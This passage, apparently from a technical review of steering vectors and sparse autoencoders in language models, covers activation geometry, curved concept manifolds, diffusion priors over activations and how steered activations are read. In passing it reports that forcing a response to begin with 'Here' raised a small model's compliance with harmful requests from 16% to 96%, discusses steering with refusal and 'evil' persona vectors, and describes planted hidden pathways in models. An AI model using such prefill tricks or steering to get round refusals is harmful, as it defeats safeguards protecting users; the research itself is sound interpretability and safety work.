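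Ordinary steering datasets can violate the diversity assumption. In the multiple-choice format of Contrastive Activation Addition, the two answers in a pair always differ in both behaviour and answer letter. If c is the change in behaviour (here, corrigibility) and l is the change in letter, every difference is c + l or c − l, depending on which letter marks the corrigible answer. Each pair needs two latents under the true dictionary of c and l, but only one under a dictionary of c + l and c − l. Sparsity therefore favours latents for "corrigible answer A" and "corrigible answer B" over a latent for corrigibility. The letters cancel in the contrast vector, but its code would include both mixed latents, and a reader might conclude that the letter mattered.

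The same pressure could affect Hiramatsu and colleagues' unsafe dictionaries. If every unsafe difference contains a shared "unsafe" part and a topic part, a dictionary that combines the shared part with each topic needs one fewer active latent for each difference. Most of the directions that passed the filters do correspond to topics, though the filters may also have selected for that.

Using Gemma 2 2B, Joshi and colleagues measured how closely latents correlated with known concept labels, with 1 as a perfect match. On simple word pairs with two correlated concepts, their autoencoder scored 0.90 and a Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.58. Three ordinary types of SAE scored at most 0.55. The advantage over Gemma Scope was smaller on more realistic data, with scores of 0.71 against 0.63 on sycophancy and 0.62 against 0.61 on refusal. A linear classifier trained on the labels scored 1.00 on sycophancy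 and 0.90 on refusal. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in realistic text, so the researchers used as many latents as the activation has dimensions, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a separate test, adding latents beyond the true number of concepts improved steering but substantially lowered the match with the labels.

Their design has a clear advantage for averaged vectors because the encoder only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so encoding an average of differences gives exactly the average of their codes. The order of averaging and encoding, which matters a lot for an ordinary SAE, makes no difference here. But without the thresholds an ordinary SAE uses, such an encoder can't separate more concepts than there are dimensions, so it suits a narrow set of changes better than general text.

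### What a dedicated dictionary costs

A dictionary trained on biomedical answers is useless for decomposing a corrigibility vector, so each new contrast needs its own SAE and enough data to train it. The prompts behind Mayne and colleagues' corrigibility vector would give only 290 training examples. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs far more data than computing a contrast vector does. They also found that changing the random seed produced a broadly similar but not identical set of concepts, and that the number of latents determines how finely the dictionary divides those concepts. They don't claim to have found the one correct decomposition.

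A general SAE also gives researchers a shared vocabulary. Its latents fire on ordinary text, so a researcher can look up examples of each one, check whether two steering vectors use the same latent, or see whether a latent is active in an unrelated conversation. A latent in a difference dictionary responds to the difference between two activations, so it has no such examples, and researchers have to interpret it by observing what happens when they steer with it. Comparing its decoder direction with those in a general dictionary would partly show what it represents, if the general dictionary has a close match.

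Interpreting directions through steering is a drawback when looking for confounds, because a direction that separates the two sets of prompts but has no visible effect on the output gets no useful description. The relevance filter is worse, because it discards directions unrelated to the positive dataset, which are the ones that would reveal a confound. The unfiltered list is therefore more useful for checking a vector for unwanted contents.

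For most vectors, it makes sense to first subtract codes produced by an existing SAE and measure Δε. If Δε is small or has no effect on behaviour, a new dictionary would add little. If Δε is large and steers the model, a dictionary trained on differences may capture what the existing SAE missed, provided there is enough data and the concepts don't always change together.

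## Curved activation geometry and where averages fall

The repairs described so far treat a concept as a direction in activation space, where points further along represent more of the concept. Averaging does little harm in that case, because the average of points on a straight line is also on the line. Some concepts instead trace a curve, and the average of points on a curve usually lies off the curve.

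### The average of points on an arc

Picture a circle of radius 1 and an arc that reaches an angle φ to either side of its midpoint. If points are spread evenly over the arc, their average lies on the line from the centre to that midpoint. Its distance from the centre is the average of cos θ over the arc, which is

(1/2φ) ∫ cos θ dθ, from −φ to φ = sin φ / φ

with φ in radians.

| Half-angle of the arc | Distance of the average from the centre | Gap between the average and the curve |
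|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 30° | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 60° | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 180° (the whole circle) | 0 | 1 |

The broader a class is, the farther its average falls from the curve. For narrow arcs the gap is roughly φ²/6, so halving the width of a class cuts the gap to about a quarter. Variance shortens any average, but the average of points on a straight line still corresponds to some intermediate value of the concept, while the centre of a circle corresponds to none.

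If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around such a circle, the average of Saturday and Sunday would lie 0.90 from the centre, the average of Monday to Wednesday 0.75, and the average of Monday to Friday 0.36.

The size of the loop also matters. If the loop has a radius of 10 and the activations have length 100, an average at its centre has a squared length only about 1% smaller than theirs. This average is off the weekday curve but could look ordinary in most tests that use the whole activation.

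A contrast vector between two points on the circle is a chord. Where the chord meets the circle, the angle between them is half the angle separating the two points, or about 26 degrees for neighbouring weekdays and 77 degrees for Tuesday and Friday. A contrast vector between nearby points therefore roughly follows the curve, while one between distant points mostly points across the circle.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

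Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether curves like these affect a model's behaviour. They recorded activations from a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B (layer 28) at the last token of each question. They used 49 questions for the weekday curve, 84 for the month curve, 48 for the letter curve and 909 for the age curve. Each average therefore covers about seven questions for a weekday or a month, ten for an age and only two for a letter.

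They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to every possible answer, with one extra entry for all other tokens. They took the square roots of these probabilities so they could use ordinary distance to measure how much two distributions differ.

If the shape of the activations governs behaviour, answers that are far apart along the activation curve should also be far apart along the output curve. The first two columns of numbers give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The last two give the total distance that outputs strayed from the output curve in a steering experiment, so lower values mean more natural outputs.

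| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations understate how much a loop bends. On a perfect circle, straight-line distance and distance along the curve have a correlation of about 0.98, because both increase until the points are on opposite sides. The weekday correlation is 0.89, so the weekday loop seems less regular than a circle.

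In the steering experiment, the researchers replaced the activation at layer 28 with 50 successive points between one answer's average activation and another's. When the points followed the curve, probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. When the points followed a straight line, probability jumped between answers that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single answer.

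The experiment was also run in reverse, by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search began on the straight line between two averages and moved towards the fitted activation curve. The activations it found matched that curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is good evidence that the curve is more than a by-product of the fitting method, although the evidence is weaker for ages.

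The pattern also holds outside these four tasks. When Llama learned an invented five-by-five grid of words from its prompt, the correlations were 0.99 along the fitted surface and 0.90 along a straight line. In a small video model of a car in a valley, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.06.

### Which averages the experiment puts off the curve

Every point on the straight path is a weighted average of two classes, so the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is the vector a researcher would get by pooling equal numbers of Tuesday and Friday questions. The steering experiment therefore also shows how a model responds to a pooled vector from mixed prompts. If the output splits between Tuesday and Friday, it fairly reflects what went into the average, even though it is a failure for someone who wants to move smoothly through the week. Probability on unrelated tokens is a failure both for steering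 and for representing the pooled prompts.

The average for a single answer lies on the fitted curve, because the curve is constructed to pass through every class average. Only points between class averages can fall off the curve, so the steering results are a reason to distrust averages over broad or mixed classes, but not averaged activations in general.

Questions with the same answer can also produce different activations. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B about larger numbers of days, the model was less certain, and they found further weekday loops arranged in something like a cylinder. An average over easy and hard questions with the answer Monday could fall between those loops.

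The comparison between the curved and straight paths is flawed because the two methods change different parts of the activation. Steering along the curve changes only the 64 dimensions used for the fit and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation. Steering along the line replaces the entire activation with a mixture of averages, which removes everything specific to the prompt. That removal may cause some of the unnatural output. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would show how much.

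Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, a follow-up on the same four tasks. They treat a smooth surface as a useful approximation and do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since their data are a few hundred facts in about 21 phrasings each. They also note that the fitted curve requires a researcher to label the averages and supply their order or the shape of the curve in advance. Their own method instead learns a geometry from differences between outputs. It gave more natural outputs than the earlier methods on weekdays and months, but not on letters and ages.

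### Beliefs about numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a concept with a continuous scale by giving Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. When the researchers held the standard deviation at 100 and moved the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Changing the standard deviation traced another curve at right angles to the first.

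They then built a contrast vector, the average activation for a mean of 700 minus the average for a mean of 300, and added half of it to activations for a mean of 300. When the predictions centred on 500, they were spread much more widely than the original distributions. Steering along the fitted curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

An equal mixture of the two distributions would behave similarly, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. One would therefore expect this wide spread if the halfway activation contained both beliefs at once.

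A wide spread can also occur naturally, though. When the researchers switched the input from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The halfway vector is off the curve for confident beliefs, but it could be close to activations the model produces when it is unsure. Measuring its distance to the activations recorded just after a switch would test this.

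### Personas and synthetic spheres

The points in *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) are closer to what steering vectors usually target. Xu and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 character descriptions and asked each character 40 questions. They represented each character by the average activation with the description minus the average without it. Every point on the surface they describe is therefore a contrast vector, so the surface provides no evidence about whether such vectors resemble single activations.

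The points varied along 15 to 23 dimensions. To measure distance along the surface, the researchers linked each point to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through the links, counting steps in rarely used directions as longer. They then tested how well different distances predicted which of two characters behaved more like a third. In Llama 3.1 8B, distance along the route gave the correct answer 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance and 64.3% for Mahalanobis distance, which ignores curvature. Guessing would give 50%. About a third of the improvement over straight-line distance therefore does not require a curved surface.

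The improvement was 11 to 12 percentage points for the quarter of pairs whose routes deviated most from a straight line, and at most 1.5 points for the quarter that deviated least. Curvature would explain this, but sparse data might too. Two thousand points are few for a space of about 20 dimensions, and a route that has to go from point to point is longer than a straight line even if the space is flat.

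Synthetic data allow a cleaner test because the researcher can set the curvature. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ and mapped them into 512 dimensions. They then moved points from one class towards the other, either in a straight line or along a curved path found by kernel PCA, a method that fits curved directions of variation. The two methods did about equally well when κ was below 2. When κ was above about 8, straight steering carried points far from the data, and above 10 the curved path strayed about a third as far as the straight one. This is consistent with the geometry, since the radius shrinks from 5 at κ = 2 to 1.25 at κ = 8, and a straight step of fixed length takes a point farther off a small sphere than a large one.

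Their evidence that real activations are strongly curved is weaker. They report that distances along a learned surface often exceed straight-line distances for activations about corrigibility, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and self-awareness. But they measure distances along the surface in activation space and straight-line distances in the compressed space of an autoencoder. If the autoencoder shrinks all lengths by a factor of three, the surface distance will be three times the straight-line distance even for flat data.

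Their steering results for language models are mixed. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the probability of the matching answer for the first two traits, and the increase in a judge's score out of 100 for the other two.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
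| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

The two models differ in which method works better for corrigibility and rudeness. If curvature is the reason, a trait can be nearly straight in one model and strongly curved in another, so a researcher would have to check each model instead of relying on a list of "curved concepts".

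### Do these findings apply to traits such as sycophancy?

Weekdays and ages have a known order, and the model's next token shows where it is on that scale. Neither is true of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested sycophancy or refusal, and that such concepts might be best described as a combination of several geometric structures, or as something else.

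Several 2026 papers suggest that sycophancy is close to linear. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) looks for features in Llama 3.1 8B that grow steadily as responses become more sycophantic. It finds that these features form linearly separable subspaces, meaning a flat boundary can separate the classes. It also finds that steering with them reduces sycophancy more than comparable methods do. But the method discards features that do not grow steadily, so it would tend to miss any curved part of the trait.

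In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), sycophantic agreement fell steeply and without reversing as steering strength rose from 0 to 2. More than 88% of responses stayed valid, and responses did not get systematically shorter. The results showed no sign of the teleportation that straight paths caused for weekdays. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that contrast vectors and persona vectors both shifted sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen models, although some Qwen conditions degraded at the largest strengths.

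Neither accurate linear classifiers nor a smooth response to steering rules out a curve in the activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the means of their number lists apart, and accuracy ranged from 87% to 99% across layers even though the activations followed a pronounced curve. Classifiers trained on two neighbouring means worked only for nearby means. A smooth response to steering is also compatible with a gentle curve, and *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* reports that its measurements could not exclude local curvature.

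Other papers found that sycophancy is hard to steer through the residual stream, where most SAEs operate. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) got better results from attention heads than from the residual stream. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that usefully controlled whether two small models gave in when users pushed back. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) suggests that the signals for different forms of sycophancy may lie in directions along which activations vary little, instead of sharing one axis. A single steering vector would work poorly on a trait made of several straight parts, just as it would on a curved one, so these failures need not mean that sycophancy is curved.

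A direct test would compare average activations for responses with no, moderate and extreme sycophancy. If the trait is linear, the moderate average should lie on the line between the other two. If the averages instead lie along a circular arc spanning 60 degrees, with the moderate one halfway, it would miss the midpoint of that line by 13% of the line's length, which a few hundred prompts at each level could probably detect. Until someone runs such a test, it seems better to assume that sycophancy is nearly linear, because steering changes it smoothly over a useful range. In that case, an average over mildly and strongly sycophantic responses would represent moderate sycophancy, and curvature would add little to the problems of the missing default component and negative coefficients.

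### How SAEs cover a curve

An SAE has only straight directions, but it can represent a curve in more than one way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses the term "capture" for the way that needs the fewest latents. If a loop lies in a plane, the same small set of latents can represent every point on the loop by giving its position in that plane. Four non-negative latents are enough, one for each direction along two axes.

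The alternative is tiling, in which each latent responds to one stretch of the curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which explains the same research, gives the example of temperature, where one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Tiling is called shattering in the extreme case, when the stretches hardly overlap. In an intermediate case called dilution, many latents represent the curve together, and their stretches partly overlap.

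To find out which of these happens, the researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which indicates dilution. On the curve representing years, many latents responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, while others encoded the decade.

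Training can favour tiling, where many latents each cover a small part of a manifold, because it rewards sparsity. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. Adding latents slowly reduced the loss as each one came to cover a shorter arc, and the improvement stopped only after dozens had been added. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile the data. The researchers do not know which case is closer to real activations.

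That uncertainty affects whether averages fall outside the SAE's training data. An average inside a loop is unlike anything in that data if natural activations all lie at about the same distance from the loop's centre. If their distance varies widely, the SAE has already learned to handle points nearer the centre.

### What a tiled dictionary returns for an average

A toy version of the weekday circle shows how tiling affects an average. Each day has one latent, with a weight of 1 in that day's direction and a bias of −0.62, just strong enough to keep it off for the neighbouring days. If positions are measured from the centre of the circle, any point closer to the centre than 0.62 activates no latent, whatever its direction.

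| Vector | Distance from the centre | Average first, then encode | Encode first, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.00 | Tuesday 0.38 | Tuesday 0.38 |
| Average of Saturday and Sunday | 0.90 | Saturday and Sunday, 0.19 each | Saturday and Sunday, 0.19 each |
| Average of Monday to Wednesday | 0.75 | Tuesday 0.13 | Monday to Wednesday, 0.13 each |
| Average of Monday to Friday | 0.36 | Nothing | Monday to Friday, 0.08 each |
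| Average of all seven days | 0 | Nothing | All seven, 0.05 each |

The average of Monday to Wednesday looks like a weak Tuesday, but the average of the whole working week does not resemble any particular day. The two orders agree for Saturday and Sunday, which are next to each other on the circle.

A contrast vector can mislead in the opposite way, by looking too strong. The average for Monday to Friday lies on Wednesday's side of the centre, and the average for Saturday and Sunday lies directly opposite. Subtracting the weekend average from the weekday average gives a vector of length 1.26 that points straight at Wednesday. Even if the researcher adds the centre of the loop back before encoding, the Wednesday latent fires at 0.64, well above its normal 0.38, while Tuesday and Thursday fire at 0.16 and Monday and Friday stay off. Someone reading that code could easily mistake a vector for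 working days for a vector for Wednesday.

Real SAEs will divide the space inside a loop differently from the toy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* includes an experiment that comes close to testing this. The researchers sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the weekday curve, encoded them and recorded the strongest latent for each. The latents divided that space into regions for particular days, so a point off the curve can still be labelled as a single day. The shape of the regions depended on the type of SAE. In TopK SAEs it depended mainly on the angle, so these SAEs would label the working-week average "Wednesday" instead of leaving it blank, unless latents for other concepts took all k places. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty divided the space with straight boundaries.

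A search that ignores the encoder would not help in the toy example. The average of Monday to Friday is exactly 0.36 times the Wednesday direction, so gradient pursuit would reconstruct it perfectly with one latent and stop. No method could do better from the averaged vector alone, because in two dimensions it is identical to a weak Wednesday. Real weekday activations differ in more than two dimensions, which may leave enough information to distinguish the average from a weak Wednesday, but the sparsest code would still tend to favour the middle day.

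A dictionary that captured the loop with four latents and no bias would reconstruct every average in the table accurately, but its code would give only a position in the plane. The average of the working week would therefore have the same code as a weak Wednesday activation. Identifying which days went into an average would require encoding the original prompts separately.

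## What happens when the vector is added to a real activation

A contrast vector is a displacement, so it may not matter that it looks nothing like an activation. Steering depends instead on whether the steered activation, ã = a + αv, still resembles something the model produces. A researcher can also interpret the vector by encoding the activation before and after the addition and comparing the two codes.

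In the running example, activations have a total variance of 3,600. If that variance were spread evenly over Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, activations would have a standard deviation of 1.25 in every direction. Adding a vector of length 10 would then move an activation 8 standard deviations along the vector's direction, which is extreme. But the squared Mahalanobis distance, which sums over all directions, would rise by only about 64 from an average of 2,304. For Gaussian data, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 68, so the change would be hard to notice. A vector of length 100 would move the activation 80 standard deviations and almost quadruple the squared distance. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and contrast vectors probably point more along the variable ones, so these figures are probably too high.

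### No prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly

Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no prompt produces the steered activation, so steering leaves the manifold in the strict sense. They also consider a vector built to turn one prompt's activation into another's, which gives a match at one token but almost surely not at the next.

Besides random initial parameters, the proof needs smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and two assumptions about the contrast prompts. The prompts must differ in length, and the prompts on one side must not all have the same token at any position. The second assumption is too strong as written, since many models put the same marker at the start of every prompt. The proof seems to need less. In two of its three cases, the construction fails only if all the positive prompts share one length or final token and all the negative prompts share another.

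The argument that there are too few prompts to fill activation space depends on treating activations as exact real numbers. A model with 2,048 dimensions, such as Llama 3.2 1B, has about 10^9864 possible activations if each number is stored in 16 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10000 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share an activation. Counting alone therefore can't rule out a prompt whose activation matches a steered one, though it doesn't show that a match is likely. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounded numbers, and they leave the question of closeness to future work.

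Their experiments do measure distance. They steered small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with a refusal vector and an "evil" persona vector, using ten prompts for each. They tried to recover a prompt from the steered activations with SipIt, an algorithm that tests every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one whose activation matches. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, with distances close to zero. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token, for any model or prompt.

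When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. The nearest natural activation the search found was therefore usually the one they had started from. At the layer where they added the vector, a steered activation is exactly |αv| away from its original, so in those cases the measured distance is the length of the added vector. Whether that is far depends on how far apart ordinary activations are. In the running example, two unrelated activations are about 85 apart, so adding a vector of length 10 leaves an activation much closer to its starting point than to most others.

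Mishra and colleagues also looked for longer prompts that would have the same effect as the refusal vector. They put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. More examples made Llama more likely to comply but moved its activations farther from the steered ones. The researchers interpret this as a different mechanism with a similar result, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because 64 examples change an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal. Measuring how far the examples move the activation along the refusal direction would be more informative.

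Much simpler methods than steering can produce the same behaviour. Making the response begin with the word "Here" raised Llama 3.2 1B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 16% to 96%, compared with 98% for steering.

### The Generative Latent Prior

Whether steering moves an activation into a region of low probability density depends on how ordinary activations are distributed. Luo and colleagues tried to learn that distribution directly with a diffusion model, the Generative Latent Prior.

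They check its quality with the Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of vectors. If the collections have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, it is

FD = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Luo and colleagues compute it from 50,000 activations on each side. Even two samples of real activations differ slightly by chance, which gives a floor.

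| Collection compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best prior | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The comparison favours the SAE because it starts from real activations, while the prior starts from noise. The prior still comes much closer to the floor than the SAE does in Llama 1B. In Llama 8B, which most of the steering experiments used, the prior is only modestly better.

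The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian that matched both would score close to the minimum, even though Finlayson and colleagues found that models process such imitations quite differently from real activations. A better check is to put the prior's output back into the model. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations with an equal share of noise, used the prior to remove the noise, and substituted the results for the originals. This raised Llama 8B's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions.

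The Fréchet distance would also be a poor measure of steering. Adding the same αv to every activation moves the mean by αv and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the distance is α²|v|² whatever the vector's direction. A vector that has no effect on later layers would therefore get the same distance as one of equal length that ruins the output. Luo and colleagues suggest that the prior's loss on a single activation could show whether that activation is unusual. This would be more useful for steered activations, and researchers could also apply it to pooled and contrast vectors.

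### Correcting a steered activation

Luo and colleagues use the prior to correct steered activations in four steps, a method they borrow from image editing:

1. Add αv to the activation, then shift and rescale each coordinate so that ordinary activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Mix the result with random noise, in equal parts.
3. Let the prior remove the noise in 20 steps.
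4. Undo the shift and rescaling.

The noise hides small details, and the prior fills them in with values that are plausible for an ordinary activation. A large shift along v remains detectable despite the noise, so the prior must produce an ordinary activation that includes a similar shift. Adding more noise allows the prior to correct the activation more, but also destroys more of the information from the prompt.

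Luo and colleagues tested the correction on 500 randomly chosen SAE decoder directions in Llama 8B and on persona vectors for three traits in the instruction-tuned version. A language model rated how strongly the text showed the concept and how fluent it was. In both cases, the corrected text showed more of the concept at the same fluency. With the "evil" persona vector, the corrected text at strength 3 was as fluent as the uncorrected text at strength 2, although both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

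In a test with positive sentiment on the same model, the correction removed repetition. With an ordinary contrast vector, the model continued "as a young child," by repeatedly saying that it had been a very good student. With the correction and stronger steering, it wrote about always having been fascinated by a story. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation.

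### Does better fluency show that steering left the distribution?

Strong steering usually damages fluency. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes a typical pattern in which the effect of steering levels off as strength increases, while repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model) rise sharply past a certain point. Many papers attribute this to activations leaving the manifold, though *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) calls that only a possible cause. The architecture in that paper keeps only the largest entries of a sparse code at later layers, which could discard unnatural parts of a steered activation, and its fluency falls more slowly as strength increases.

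The gains from the prior support the usual explanation, but other explanations are possible. The correction might improve fluency partly by weakening the push, which would help even without the prior. That can't account for the whole gain, because the correction also outperforms weaker uncorrected pushes.

The noise might also help by itself. Much of the bad text is repetitive, and a different random change at every token could break the repetition. However, Luo and colleagues found that better-trained priors gave better steering in Llama 1B, even though every prior received the same amount of noise. Steering with noise from a prior that had learned only the mean and covariance would be a useful control.

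A third possibility is that a long steering vector weakens the influence of the prompt. Each layer normalises its input, so adding a large vector shrinks the rest of that input. If αv is at right angles to the original activation and equally long, the original activation reaches the next layer at 71% of its usual strength. If αv is twice as long, that falls to 45%. The model would then have less information about what it was writing, even if the new activation were ordinary for some other text. The prior could help by restoring a more typical balance.

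Fluency scores are a loose measure of how natural an activation is. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) reports a coherence score of 0.64 out of 1 for unsteered text from Gemma 2 2B. With one kind of steering, the score rose to about 0.71 before falling, though the steered activations can hardly have been more natural than the unsteered ones. Perplexity can also mislead, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and so gets a good score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) cites several studies that found perplexity unreliable as a measure of quality.

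The prior is good evidence that unnatural activations cause some of the damage when the steering vector is about as long as an activation or longer. The evidence is weaker for gentle steering. The correction raises the loss even on unsteered activations, and a small push may do too little damage to justify that. Wurgaft and colleagues also got more natural outputs by using curved paths that stay close to real activations, but those results come from large moves too.

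### Why the same vector fails on some prompts

A steering vector that works on average often has no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. The size of the move can't by itself explain this difference, because adding αv moves every activation by the same amount.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes steering failures to behaviours that a single direction doesn't represent well. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the vector.

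A rival explanation is that the contrast vector points in the wrong direction. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compute a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the squared length of the contrast vector by the variance within the two sets of activations. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. In synthetic data, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the contrast vector matched the true direction.

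The sampling formula predicts the synthetic result, because a larger gap relative to the noise makes the average more accurate. It is less clear that this explains the results in real models, because a contrast vector averaged over a few hundred matched pairs should already be close to the true gap between the means. Part of the correlation may also come from vector length. If the researchers didn't rescale the vectors to a common length, a longer vector would have both a higher ratio and a larger effect at each strength.

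*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) focuses on curvature, or how quickly the effect of a small change in the steering vector itself changes. A few "sharp" directions have very high curvature, and steering along them reversed the intended behaviour on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the setting. Removing the sharp part of a steering vector left a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.974 to the original, but typically cut the curvature along it to a quarter. Two vectors can therefore be about equally far from real activations and still differ substantially in how the model responds to them. An SAE reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original could likewise omit a small part that has a large effect.

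A successful intervention may not work by the model's usual mechanism, even if it keeps activations close to real ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from the natural distribution, which later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that ordinary text never uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can distinguish the two kinds. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but interventions such as adding a difference between averages could activate them.

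Among interventions that produced the intended answer, distance to the nearest natural activation did not reliably identify which ones had used a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that used the planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. A better test was to limit later neurons to their range on ordinary prompts and measure how much of the decision disappeared. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of that range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

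Planted pathways are artificial, and Liu and Chen found little sign of natural ones in GPT-2 and Pythia. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in those models depended on individual neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on subject–verb agreement, but that intervention used an optimised direction that had to avoid the model's main one. So there is no strong reason to think ordinary steering relies on hidden pathways, but a short distance at the steering layer doesn't rule this out.

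### Encoding the activation before and after steering

For reading a vector, a steered activation has a clear advantage over the vector itself, because it keeps the default component. The researcher encodes a and a + αv with an ordinary SAE and subtracts the first code from the second:

change in latent i = f_i(a + αv) − f_i(a)

Adding the vector v, scaled by α, to an activation changes the input to latent i by α times the dot product of v with the latent's encoder row, regardless of the activation. Whether the latent's value changes depends on how close its input was to the threshold.

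In the toy autoencoder, the contrast vector contains cat at +4 and dog at −4. Each content latent fires at 3 on its own topic. Adding the vector once to three different activations gives these changes:

| Original activation | Cat latent | Dog latent | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| About dogs | 0 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| About birds | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| About cats | 3 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

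Latent D, which dominated the code of the bare vector, stays off throughout. The comparison correctly gives "more cat, less dog" on the dog activation. On the other two, it misses the negative half of the vector, because a latent that is already off can't go lower.

The result therefore depends on which activations the vector is added to. Activations from the negative prompts that produced the vector are a natural place to start, since they contain whatever the vector subtracts. With general text, most of the negative entries won't show up, because only active latents can decrease, and in the Gemma Scope SAE from the earlier examples, only about 1% of latents are active on a typical token.

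### How steering strength changes the reading

Adding the same vector to the dog activation at different strengths gives readings with different emphases.

| Strength α | Change in the cat latent | Change in the dog latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −2 |
| 1 | +3 | −3 |
| 2 | +7 | −3 |
| 4 | +15 | −3 |

At low strength, the vector looks like "less dog", because the cat latent hasn't yet reached its threshold. At high strength it looks like "more cat", because the dog latent is already at zero and can't fall further. The vector contains equal amounts of both changes, but only the reading at strength 1 shows this.

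With a real SAE, adding the vector at a very small scale changes only latents that are already active or close to their thresholds. If the researcher averages these changes over a lot of text, latents that fire often will contribute the most. Adding the vector at a very large scale turns on many irrelevant latents, just as scaling up the vector alone does, and takes the activation outside the range where the SAE works well.

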